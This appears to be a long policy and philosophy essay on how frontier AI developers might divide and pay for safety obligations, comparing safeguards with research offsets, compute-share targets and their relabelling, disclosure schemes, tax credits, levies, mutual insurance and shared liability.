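One reply is that developers create much of the need and profit from the activity that creates it. Governments also can't buy everything that is missing, since only a developer can provide early access to its unreleased models. This reply is convincing for research on model behaviour, shared tests and defence against new AI-enabled attacks, but weak for civil work with no particular connection to AI. Undersupply therefore helps show which work needs funding, but a developer owes that funding only if it also caused the problem, profits from it, promised to help or is unusually able to.

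### A swap that looks like a bargain

If developers have several safety obligations, a developer will eventually propose doing more to meet one and less to meet another. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a $50 million safeguard would avert $500 million of expected harm to the public. The developer skips the safeguard and instead gives $100 million to outside research, which it expects to avert $600 million of harm from AI systems in general.

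Judged only by the total, this is a good trade. The public faces $100 million less expected harm than if the developer had bought the safeguard. After subtracting the extra $50 million the developer spent, society is $50 million better off. The developer also can't be accused of trying to save money, since it paid twice what the safeguard would have cost.

But the developer has other options.

| What the developer pays for | Cost | Expected harm averted | Net benefit |
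|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard only | $50 million | $500 million | $450 million |
| The research only | $100 million | $600 million | $500 million |
| The safeguard and half the research | $100 million | $800 million | $700 million |
| The safeguard and all the research | $150 million | $1,100 million | $950 million |

The table is based on the assumptions that the safeguard and the research avert different harms, and that half the research money does half the good. If the best projects are funded first, half the money would do more than half the good. The developer could therefore avert at least $200 million more harm with the same $100 million by keeping the safeguard. Giving all the money to research makes sense only if the developer can't spend more than $100 million and the research needs all of it.

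In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson make the same point about offsets in general. A person who does something harmful and then donates could usually have donated without doing the harm. So even someone who cares only about results should usually reject the combination of harm and donation.

They allow an exception when the harmful act provides the money, as when a polluting business trip pays for a large donation. AI developers could argue similarly that revenue from a quick release can pay for safety research. That argument doesn't work here, because skipping the safeguard saves only $50 million and the developer is giving away $100 million.

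A developer might offer to fund the research only if it can skip the safeguard. A regulator with the power to require the safeguard should do so and treat the research as a separate matter. Without that power, accepting the offer could be the best the regulator can do.

### Preventing harm or donating afterwards

Friedman thought that companies should make money and leave charitable giving to their shareholders. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that a company should serve its shareholders, but point out that shareholders care about more than money. Someone who pays extra for an electric car because it pollutes less may also want the companies she owns shares in to pollute less, even if they earn less.

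In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a more profitable dirty one. A shareholder who is asked to vote will choose the clean action if

π_clean > π_dirty − λd

Here π is the profit from each action, d is the damage the dirty action does to other people, and λ is the weight the shareholder gives to that damage, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as her own money). In the invented case, skipping the safeguard adds $50 million to profit and does $500 million of expected damage. The shareholder will vote for the safeguard if λ is above 50/500, or 0.1, which means she cares more than a tenth as much about other people's money as about her own.

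A follower of Friedman would say that a shareholder could instead take the extra profit and donate it. Hart and Zingales reply with the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. If shareholders are worried about shootings, it may be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling the magazines than to sell them and pay out profits for shareholders to spend on gun control. Donating works as well as prevention only if individuals can undo what the company did at a reasonable cost, and Hart and Zingales see no reason to think they always can. For example, shareholders cannot use their dividends to recover every copy of a model's weights once they have been stolen.

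Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman where harm is separable from the way a company makes its money. If the "clean" action is just a $10 million gift that does $10 million of good, shareholders can make that gift themselves, and any shareholder with λ below 1 would rather have the money.

The argument therefore supports a developer's duty to make its own products safe, since only the developer can add the safeguards. It doesn't support corporate gifts to unrelated charities. Opening a model to outside researchers falls in between, because it isn't part of making the product, but shareholders couldn't do it with their dividends.

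However, the argument doesn't rule out funding research instead of a safeguard. Hart and Zingales say only that donating "might not be as efficient" as preventing harm, and they are discussing donations by shareholders, not by the company. If a research project averted far more harm per dollar than a safeguard, an argument about efficiency would favour the research. Showing that the developer should still buy the safeguard would require a moral reason to treat causing harm differently from failing to help.

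### Not harming and helping

Hart and Zingales' shareholders make a distinction like this. One of them might pick up litter that she dropped but walk past the same litter if someone else had dropped it. Many moral theories also hold that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. On these theories, the $500 million and the $600 million can't simply be compared, because the developer would be responsible for the harm, whereas giving nothing to research would only be a failure to help.

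Philosophers have worked out the details mostly by asking whether people may fly or drive if they then buy carbon offsets. John and colleagues distinguish four kinds of offset with the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick over Gemma's foot.

| What the offset does | Hiroki's version | A developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the harm | He catches the brick | It fixes the model before anyone is hurt |
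| Compensates the victim | He pays Gemma's hospital bills | It pays the people its model has harmed |
| Protects other people from similar harm | He gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | It funds research that makes other developers' models safer |
| Helps other people in some different way | He gives to UNICEF | It funds medical care unrelated to AI |

John and colleagues argue that on standard theories of this type, only preventing the harm can make the original act permissible. They describe an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety measures that save at least as many people elsewhere. Almost everyone would agree that he acted wrongly. The invented swap has the same structure, although the developer only risks people's lives, while the arsonist deliberately burns an occupied house.

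That difference matters, because we allow people to impose some risks on others, for example by driving. Barry and Cullity (2022), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when a second action that lowers risk can make up for a first that raises it, and answer that it sometimes can. Their examples involve motor boats that leak a toxin into a river from which people downstream get their water:

- Meg goes boating and runs a machine that removes as much toxin as her boat adds. Nobody's risk goes up, so she has imposed none.
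- Greg does the same, but he runs his machine in a different river. He has raised the risk for one town and lowered it for another, and it isn't clear how the benefit to the second town could justify the risk to the first.
- A third boater removes the toxin because the people downstream have already paid him to. He can't also count this work as making up for his own trip.
- A fourth pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then goes himself. Barry and Cullity give no credit for this, because he has replaced Ned's pollution with his own.

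The research swap looks more like the last three cases than like Meg's. If the research mainly protects people who use other companies' models, the developer is in Greg's position. If the developer had already promised the money, it is like the boater who had been paid. If the research works by making other developers less dangerous, the swap resembles paying Ned to stay at home.

Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the Wharton School, thinks the rule about Ned is too strict. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, he imagines a river that already contains 1,000 units of toxin. A boater's trip adds 100 units, and he can remove 100 units for $100. Ned is about to add another 100 but would stay at home for $50. If the boater spends all $100 on removal, the river ends up with 1,100 units, because Ned still goes. If he pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on removal, it ends up with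 1,050. The people downstream would prefer the second option, but Barry and Cullity's rule forbids it.

Berkey proposes instead that the boater must spend at least the cost of removing all of his own toxin, in whatever way best protects the people he puts at risk. He therefore can't save money just because someone else was about to do wrong. The proposal also allows him, to some extent, to prevent other people's pollution instead of cleaning up his own.

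Berkey's rule still favours the safeguard in the invented case. The developer would have to spend at least $50 million. Each dollar spent on the safeguard averts $10 of expected harm, compared with $6 for the research, which may not protect the same people. His rule would favour research only if it protected those people better than the safeguard would.

### Testing the swap

The argument so far assumes that the research will avert $600 million in harm, as the developer expects. That is only $100 million more than the safeguard would avert, so the swap fails by its own standard if the research averts less than five-sixths of the expected amount.

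Additionality is the part of a contribution that nobody would have made anyway. If a charity would otherwise have paid for a quarter of the research, or the developer had already planned to do a quarter of it for its own product, the developer's gift averts only $450 million of harm, and the public would have been better off with the safeguard. Both cases are quite likely, given that companies prefer research that helps them sell their models. The safeguard is much less likely to have happened anyway, because only the developer could have installed it.

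Delays in research also favour the safeguard, which works from the day of release. Suppose the research is worth $120 million a year for five years, until new kinds of models make it obsolete. If the results arrive a year late, their total value falls from $600 million to $480 million.

Delay is less of a problem for carbon offsets. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of about six months. If that person offsets everything, but each offset takes effect a year late, only about a thousandth of the harm remains, or roughly four hours of life, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. In the AI example, a one-year delay loses a fifth of the benefit. The loss could be larger if a model is most dangerous just after release, before defenders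 have adapted to it.

An expected value already allows for the chance that the research will fail, so the concern is bias in the estimate rather than uncertainty itself. Developers can test a safeguard on the model it is meant for, but nobody can test a research project before it has happened. A developer that wants to skip a safeguard can look through dozens of projects and choose the one with the highest forecast. Small errors also multiply. If 90 percent of the research would not have happened otherwise and its true value is 90 percent of the forecast, it averts $486 million of harm, which is less than the safeguard would avert.

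The sum also doesn't show who bears the harm. Perhaps the safeguard would have stopped criminals from using the model to attack hospitals in poor countries, while the research mainly helps large companies supervise their AI agents. The patients would be at greater risk so that other people could be safer. A supporter of the swap might reply that nobody can predict whom AI will harm, and that nobody's prospects get worse if the research lowers everyone's risk by at least as much as the missing safeguard raises it.

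Barry and Cullity accept reasoning of this kind for carbon offsets that remove gas from the air. They compare such offsets to shaking a bag of numbered balls before a draw that decides who will be harmed. Shaking the bag will probably change who is harmed, but it doesn't raise anyone's risk.

John and colleagues think equal risk isn't enough. They imagine a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest, which lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. She still seems to have acted wrongly. The example is less decisive than it looks, because much of our reaction may come from her intent to kill, and a developer that skips a safeguard doesn't want anybody to be hurt. But a developer can use the lottery argument only if the research protects the same people from risks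 at least as large, and a general donation to AI safety research rarely comes with evidence of that.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement to protect the same people one endangers. H. Orri Stefánsson argues that carbon offsets don't reduce the risk to the people one's emissions endanger, so there is a stronger moral case for giving the money to highly effective charities. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, also thinks that doing more good sometimes takes priority. This is the best philosophical support for the swap, but it only addresses how to spend money given that the emissions happen, not whether the emissions were acceptable. Barry and Cullity reply that someone who could have avoided imposing a serious risk can't justify it by spending the savings on other people. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) adds that if an offset meets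 even some of our duties to the people we endanger, we have a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity.

If the people a safeguard would have protected knowingly accepted a contribution to public goods in its place, they would have much less to complain about. A developer can't ask everyone its model might affect, but a government could decide on behalf of its citizens. That would be better than letting the developer decide for them, although it wouldn't cover people in other countries.

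A developer that funds research in place of its own safety work may still owe something to people who are later hurt, even if everyone had reason to accept that swap in advance, because the research money did not go to them. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people who suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from risky activities that benefit society. He considers the question within contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules nobody could reasonably reject, and finds that the answer depends on which version of the theory one accepts.

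### Three rules for exchange

Few real choices will be as lopsided as the invented case. Suppose the same developer could take a further precaution costing $50 million that averts only $5 million of expected harm. If spending the $50 million on research would avert $300 million of expected harm, it seems perverse to insist on the precaution. A rule for exchanging contributions should produce sensible results in both this case and the earlier one.

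| Rule | Safeguard that averts $500 million | Precaution that averts $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Free exchange | The developer may fund research instead | The developer may fund research instead |
| Fixed minimum, with exchange above it | The developer must buy the safeguard | The developer may fund research instead |
| No exchange | The developer must buy the safeguard | The developer must take the precaution if its duty covers it, and any research is extra |

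A sound argument for free exchange is that the public cares about the total danger, not about which budget paid to reduce it. In the earlier example of three developers, a careful firm did more good by publishing a technique that everyone could use than it would have done by eliminating its own risk. A rule that pushed this firm to perfect its own models before helping anyone else would leave the public in more danger.

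Free exchange would be most attractive to careless firms, because they have the most to gain from buying their way out of expensive precautions. They would have a strong incentive to overestimate what their donations achieve. Free exchange also has no natural limit. If a firm can use $600 million of benefits to excuse $500 million of expected harm, it is hard to see why it couldn't use $60 billion to excuse $50 billion.

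John and colleagues generalize this into a dilemma. If an offset can excuse one wrong, a slightly larger offset should excuse a slightly worse wrong, and so on up to the arsonist's. Avoiding that conclusion requires picking a point at which offsets suddenly stop excusing wrongs, and any such point looks arbitrary.

A rule against all exchange avoids the dilemma. It is also the easiest to enforce, because checking whether a developer has installed a safeguard does not require estimating the value of research. The rule keeps developers answerable to the people they endanger, however much good they do elsewhere. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) supports the moral idea behind the rule, arguing that avoiding emissions is better than offsetting them even if the net result is the same.

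How wasteful this rule is depends on what the duty covers. If developers must take every possible precaution, they will spend $50 million to avert $5 million of harm. If they need only take reasonable care, they can skip that precaution, but they aren't required to spend the savings on research. The public gets the $300 million benefit only if developers have a separate, large enough duty to fund research.

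Setting a fixed minimum and allowing exchange above it avoids the worst results of both rules. This approach has a precedent in NATO's minimum for core defence and resembles Berkey's proposal. Berkey's minimum is an amount of money, which makes sense for a boater who knows what it costs to remove his toxin. For AI developers, the minimum should be a level of safety, because they can't remove all of their risk at any known price, and a developer that spends badly could reach a spending target while its models stay dangerous.

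John and colleagues could fairly call any choice of minimum arbitrary, but that is a bigger problem for a moral theory than for a regulation. Speed limits are arbitrary to within a few miles an hour, and they are still useful. A more practical worry is that a minimum set too low, perhaps by a body that developers have captured, would permit them to be careless.

The fixed minimum seems the best of the three rules, provided that a body other than the developer sets the minimum and approves the exchanges. It should credit only work that nobody would otherwise have done, and preferably only once there are results. If it can't estimate a contribution's value even roughly, it would do better to refuse the exchange.

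The minimum would also have to rise as research succeeds. Suppose a developer funds research instead of taking an expensive precaution, and the research produces a safeguard that does the same job for $1 million. The developer would then have to install the safeguard, even though it had paid for the research.

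## How large each developer's share should be, and how to collect it

A developer that meets a fixed minimum for the safety of its own models still needs to know how much it owes to work that benefits everyone. Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have to raise $300 million a year for shared research and testing. Annual revenue is $60 billion for Alder, $30 billion for Birch and $10 billion for Cedar. Alder and Birch each use 40 percent of the three firms' combined computing power for training, and Cedar uses 20 percent.

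### Three ways to divide $300 million

| Rule | Alder pays | Birch pays | Cedar pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts | $100 million (0.17% of revenue) | $100 million (0.33%) | $100 million (1%) |
| In proportion to revenue | $180 million (0.3%) | $90 million (0.3%) | $30 million (0.3%) |
| In proportion to training compute | $120 million (0.2%) | $120 million (0.4%) | $60 million (0.6%) |

Equal shares make sense if the firms have promised them, as club members do when they agree to a flat fee. The other grounds for an obligation (causing the risk, profiting from it and being able to reduce it) support equal shares only if the firms are alike. Equal shares also reward mergers. If Alder bought Cedar, two firms would remain and each would pay $150 million. Alder and Cedar would save $50 million between them, and Birch would pay $50 million more because of a deal it had no part in.

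Dividing by revenue roughly fits two grounds, profit and ability to pay, though a firm can have high revenue and still lose money. Accountants already measure revenue, but for some companies it is unclear which revenue should count. Google and Meta, for example, use AI throughout services that earn their money from advertising. They would owe little for their size if only sales of AI models counted, but counting all their revenue would make them pay for much business that has little to do with frontier AI.

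Setting each developer's share by its training compute is meant to charge firms for the risk they create. More compute generally produces more capable models, which can do more damage. Large data centres are also hard to hide. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman suggests a formula that also includes revenue from AI products and the number of weights in a model. He compares it to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, charges riskier banks more.

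But compute doesn't measure how careful a firm is. In the earlier example of three developers, two had a 1 percent yearly risk of a serious accident and the third had a 10 percent risk. If Cedar is the careless one, dividing the fund in proportion to risk would cost Alder and Birch $25 million each and Cedar $250 million, over four times what Cedar pays under the compute rule. A formula that relies heavily on size could also miss new designs that reach dangerous capabilities at smaller scales, a problem Friedman himself warns of in rules based on a fixed model size.

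The rules also affect firms' behavior. Under the compute rule, if Cedar halved its training compute and the others didn't change theirs, its share would fall from 20 percent to about 11 percent, and its bill from $60 million to $33 million. That is useful if the aim is to discourage large training runs, but Cedar would save just as much by cutting compute for safety experiments, unless the rule exempted them. The revenue rule acts as a small tax on all sales, including those of very safe products.

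The rule should probably depend on what the money is for. Revenue is a reasonable basis for funding research that the whole industry and the public can use, because it can raise money reliably without driving small firms out. Risk is a better basis for paying for accidents, because the charge should give a careless firm a reason to improve. A fund with both purposes could mix the rules. If half the $300 million depended on revenue and half on compute, Alder would pay $150 million, Birch $105 million and Cedar $45 million.

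### Spending targets

These rules divide a total that somebody has already chosen. A spending target instead sets each firm's spending directly, usually as a percentage of a budget. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

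A firm with a $15 billion research budget would have to spend $5 billion. That isn't directly comparable to the hypothetical $300 million fund, despite being much larger, because the firm could spend all of it on its own models. A target of this kind would probably increase safety work overall without ensuring that any other developer could use the results.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a new team that would work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never got close to that amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips.

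One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate its 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the final year. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power each year as the second, and OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping its word under either.

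The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company's total tripled every year, the promised 20 units would be 20 percent of the total in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second and 0.7 percent in the fourth. So a firm could fully honour such a promise and still end up devoting a tiny share of its compute to it.

*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its real share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been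 realistic.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous former insiders, and the 1 to 2 percent may refer to a larger total than the promised one. But according to both reports, the team got far less than OpenAI had led people to expect. The promise had some value to the company in the meantime. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool".

A little-noticed post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), proposes that developers devote 25 percent of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The post puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25 percent comes from a loose comparison with what nuclear plants spend on safety, so there is little reason to trust the exact figure. But tying the duty to capability is a good idea, because the duty then begins when the danger has grown,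 and a firm can't escape it by redefining what counts as a year.

A target should also specify where the compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's model, taking it from customers does not affect when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time but also postpones benefits to customers.

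At the paper's baseline settings, shifting compute early from serving customers to safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk starts lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The starting risks are assumptions, so the numbers aren't forecasts, but they are some evidence that a safety target can be worthwhile without slowing the frontier. The model also gives some support for fixed percentages, because committing to one before anybody knows which safety methods will work does little harm, unless the safety work also makes AI models more capable.

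### How relabelling defeats a target

That exception is a serious problem for targets, because a firm can often choose what to call such work. Anthropic has published one of the few real figures for a developer's safety compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

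Suppose another firm uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety alone, 64 for capability alone, and 30 for work that helps both about equally, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. If the firm counts the mixed work as capability, its safety share is 6 percent. If it counts that work as safety, its share is 36 percent, which meets a one-third target without any change to its research.

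A researcher who wants more chips will learn to describe a project as safety work if the safety budget has room. This doesn't require anyone at the firm to lie, and the description may even be true. A firm can also meet a compute target wastefully, by running large experiments from which it learns little.

Counting all mixed work as capability makes relabelling harder, but it gives a firm no credit for some valuable research. A compute figure also leaves out researchers' work. Suppose a firm spends $800 million on research computing, 6 percent of it on safety, and $200 million on researchers' pay, 40 percent of it on safety. Its total safety spending is $128 million, or about 13 percent of its budget. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports a similar warning from Anthropic that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing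 power. It would therefore be unfair to compare Anthropic's 6 percent directly with Bengio and colleagues' one-third, because the two figures measure different things.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would work even if companies adjusted or reframed their activities to get around it. They argue that it is better to count harmless work as capability research than to let capability research pass as something else. They ignore activities that use very little compute. If even their definition proves too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, which would make the rule simpler but remove any credit for safety.

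### What firms could disclose

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. Their example looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding back into training | 2% |
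| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the company would publish descriptions of about 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If relabelling were widespread, a sample of that size would probably include an example of it. If a tenth of the compute in this category were going to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects was mislabelled would be about 96 percent. If only a hundredth were, the chance would be 26 percent. The auditor would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, which might be the hardest part.

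Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company could do capability research on computers the disclosure didn't cover, or misclassify work without explicit deception. They don't think their basic method would withstand a company determined to evade it, but they argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research, which is their main aim. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 4 percent that their example gives to other research. A disclosure could then show that a company had cut capability research without showing whether it had met a modest safety target.

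Reporting mixed work separately would help with a safety target, because readers could then see both the 6 percent and the 36 percent in the earlier example. Companies would also need common definitions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed will monitor measures such as its compute allocation. That would make Anthropic's figures more credible, but not comparable with another company's.

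Penalties for false reports matter too. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the breakdown in the safety framework that California already requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives to check the figures more carefully if they could be penalized for signing something false. OpenAI's Superalignment promise came with no published calculation and no penalty.

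### Tax credits and penalties

A government could make safety research cheaper instead of setting a target for it. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company must spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with any necessary redactions, and keep a public safety policy up to date. The credit would expire after ten years, which would force a review of whether it worked.

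The publication rule is a strength because it pays companies to produce research that others can use. But a 25 percent credit would close little of the gap in research spending. In the earlier calculation, a firm that captured a tenth of the benefits of its research spent $1 million when the best amount was $100 million. With the credit, each extra dollar of research would cost the firm 75 cents, so it would spend about $1.8 million. The credit would have to cover 90 percent of the cost to raise the firm's spending to $100 million.

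The yearly baseline weakens the credit further. If only the increase earns the credit, an extra dollar earns the firm 25 cents this year but also raises the baseline, which costs the firm 25 cents next year if its spending is still growing. A firm that alternated between spending $100 million and $200 million would earn the credit every other year, while one that rose to $200 million and stayed there would earn it once, even though the memo's stated aim is to reward sustained investment. A baseline fixed at one early year would avoid this.

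The other difficulty is that companies could relabel work they already do. The memo lists eight areas that qualify, including data privacy and research on how people and AI work together, and companies already do a lot of both to improve their products. Taxpayers would also be paying firms to reduce risks that the firms create, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those who cause a risk should pay to reduce it, although it may still cost the public less than doing nothing.

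In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes combining tax credits with penalties. Firms would get a credit for safety research, and consumers would get one for buying AI products certified as reliable. A firm whose AI posed a risk to the public would pay a tax surcharge and return tax benefits it had received, with larger penalties for worse conduct. The proposal is partly meant to make developers pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people.

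Suppose Cedar has received $10 million in credits and then releases a model without adequate safeguards. Taking back the credits removes the reward but leaves Cedar no worse off than a careless firm that never applied for them. Most of the penalty must therefore come from the surcharge, and to set it correctly the tax authority would need to know how dangerous the model is. Arbel acknowledges the danger of safety-washing and would have the tax authority demand detailed documentation and use the industry's emerging benchmarks, drawing on its experience of judging claims for ordinary research credits. That experience is in deciding whether a project counts as research, which is much easier than deciding whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

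The consumer credit has a narrower use. It could help a hospital choose a more reliable model, but a more reliable model doesn't necessarily protect strangers from misuse. The credit would do little to protect them unless the certificate covered harm to third parties.

### A compulsory levy

Britain has replaced voluntary contributions with a levy in another industry, gambling. Companies used to choose how much to give towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, and the government complained that some gave as little as £1. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling.

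A levy of 0.3 percent of revenue on the three invented AI firms would raise the $300 million. Unlike with a voluntary fund, Cedar couldn't gain by dropping out while its rivals paid. A levy also gives researchers a fairly steady income, whereas a donor can lose interest after one round of grants.

Some of the money may replace gifts the firms would have made anyway. If Alder had been giving $50 million a year to outside research and now stops, the levy adds only $250 million. The government could let Alder deduct its gifts from its bill, but then Alder would choose the recipients again and have a reason to relabel its other spending as gifts. Accepting some loss of voluntary giving would probably be better.

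A flat levy doesn't reward caution, since Cedar pays the same 0.3 percent whether its yearly accident risk is 1 or 10 percent. As a partial remedy, a government could set different rates, as Britain does, and charge more for broad kinds of activity that it considers riskier, such as selling agents that act on their own. It wouldn't have to measure each firm's risk exactly. The money would still need to be spent by a body that the payers didn't control. Paying the levy should not excuse carelessness, so a firm that paid it would still have to meet the minimum for its own models.

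### Insurance that pays for research

An insurer has a direct interest in preventing accidents, because it pays for them. It can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them unless they follow its safety rules. It may also fund research that makes accidents less likely and pass the results to its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. (Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, though the company didn't fund the research.)

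Suppose a mutual covers each of the three firms for up to $20 billion, and every accident uses up the full amount. With yearly accident risks of 1, 1 and 10 percent, the expected claims are $200 million a year for Alder, $200 million for Birch and $2 billion for Cedar. If premiums match these risks, Cedar pays a fifth of its revenue and has a very strong reason to become safer.

The mutual would also have a reason to buy research that no careful firm would buy for itself. For example, Alder might be able to spend $300 million a year developing and maintaining a technique that would cut every member's risk by a quarter. The technique would save Alder only $50 million in expected claims, but it would save the three firms $600 million in total. The mutual could pay Alder to do the work and give the technique to every member. An agreement among the firms could do the same, but the mutual already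 has the money and can refuse to cover a member that doesn't use the technique.

Insurance can also make firms less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. Trout therefore asks whether the insurer's precautions do more good than this moral hazard does harm, and cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win business, or encouraging customers to complete paperwork that protects them from lawsuits without making anyone safer. A single insurer would not have to compete on price. Trout would also bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because that company would in effect be insuring itself.

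The mutual could still set the wrong premiums, because with so few serious accidents it might have no reliable way to tell a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent one. Like a judgment-proof developer, it would also have no financial reason to limit damage above $20 billion, the most it could have to pay.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

Friedman's proposal addresses damage that a firm can't pay for. If a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. American states similarly require surviving insurers to pay customers' claims when an insurance company fails.

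Suppose Cedar can pay $20 billion and causes an accident that costs $50 billion. Alder and Birch would split the remaining $30 billion, owing $15 billion each if the formula rated them as equally risky. With a 10 percent chance of such an accident each year, each careful firm would expect to lose $1.5 billion a year because of Cedar. A free safety tool that halved Cedar's risk would save each of them $750 million a year, far more than either pays into the $300 million fund. Shared liability would therefore give firms a selfish reason to develop safety methods and share them for free. Friedman thinks firms might also agree on common practices and outside audits, or set up mutuals as large American law firms have done.

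Friedman discusses the worry that Cedar would take more risks if others had to pay. His cleanest solution is to make Cedar spend everything it has first. That could destroy a firm whose survival was in the public interest, such as one close to a breakthrough in safety. He therefore also considers starting the shared payments earlier and treating them as loans that Cedar must repay. He adds that firms already ignore damage beyond what they can pay. Under his scheme, rivals would bear the cost of that carelessness instead of victims, who usually can't press Cedar to improve as rivals can.

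A risk-based formula only partly solves the problem. Cedar's high rating raises what it pays after other firms' accidents, but those firms are careful and rarely have any. Cedar is bankrupt after its own accident, so Alder and Birch pay. Cedar may therefore lose very little from the new rule even though it creates most of the risk, and the scheme depends on Alder and Birch being able to influence Cedar. They have no automatic right to inspect its models. They might find it easier to lobby for rules that drive Cedar out of business, and they would have a reason to oppose any new competitor.

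The scheme also depends on courts first holding the responsible firm liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Some disasters would cost more than the whole industry could pay, especially if they caused AI companies' shares to collapse. For smaller catastrophes, the scheme would at least get more money to victims. It would work better alongside insurance, which collects money from the risky firm before an accident and raises the amount of damage at which the other firms have to pay.

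### Taxes on AI wealth are a different matter

Some proposed taxes on AI companies are meant to share their gains, and paying one would not fulfil a safety obligation. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would require AI companies to hand over half their shares (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). A public fund would hold the shares and make yearly payments to Americans. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity.

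That is an argument about who deserves the profits, and it would still apply if AI were perfectly safe. Under the plan, Alder, Birch and Cedar would all give up half their shares, however careful they were, and the plan would not guarantee any of the $300 million for research and testing. Sanders treats safety separately. In September he called for binding international rules instead of voluntary standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

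The plan could still affect safety indirectly. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. A government whose citizens received yearly payments from AI profits might hesitate to order a profitable model off the market. But those citizens would also suffer from an accident, so the public would have more reason for caution than an ordinary investor. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

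### Small firms, open models and firms abroad

A levy could exempt small firms by applying only to revenue above a threshold. California's main duties for frontier developers already begin at $500 million of revenue. If a firm that crossed that line owed 0.3 percent of all its revenue, it would owe nothing at $499 million and about $1.5 million at $501 million. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the firm would owe $3,000 at $501 million and would have no reason to stay below the threshold.

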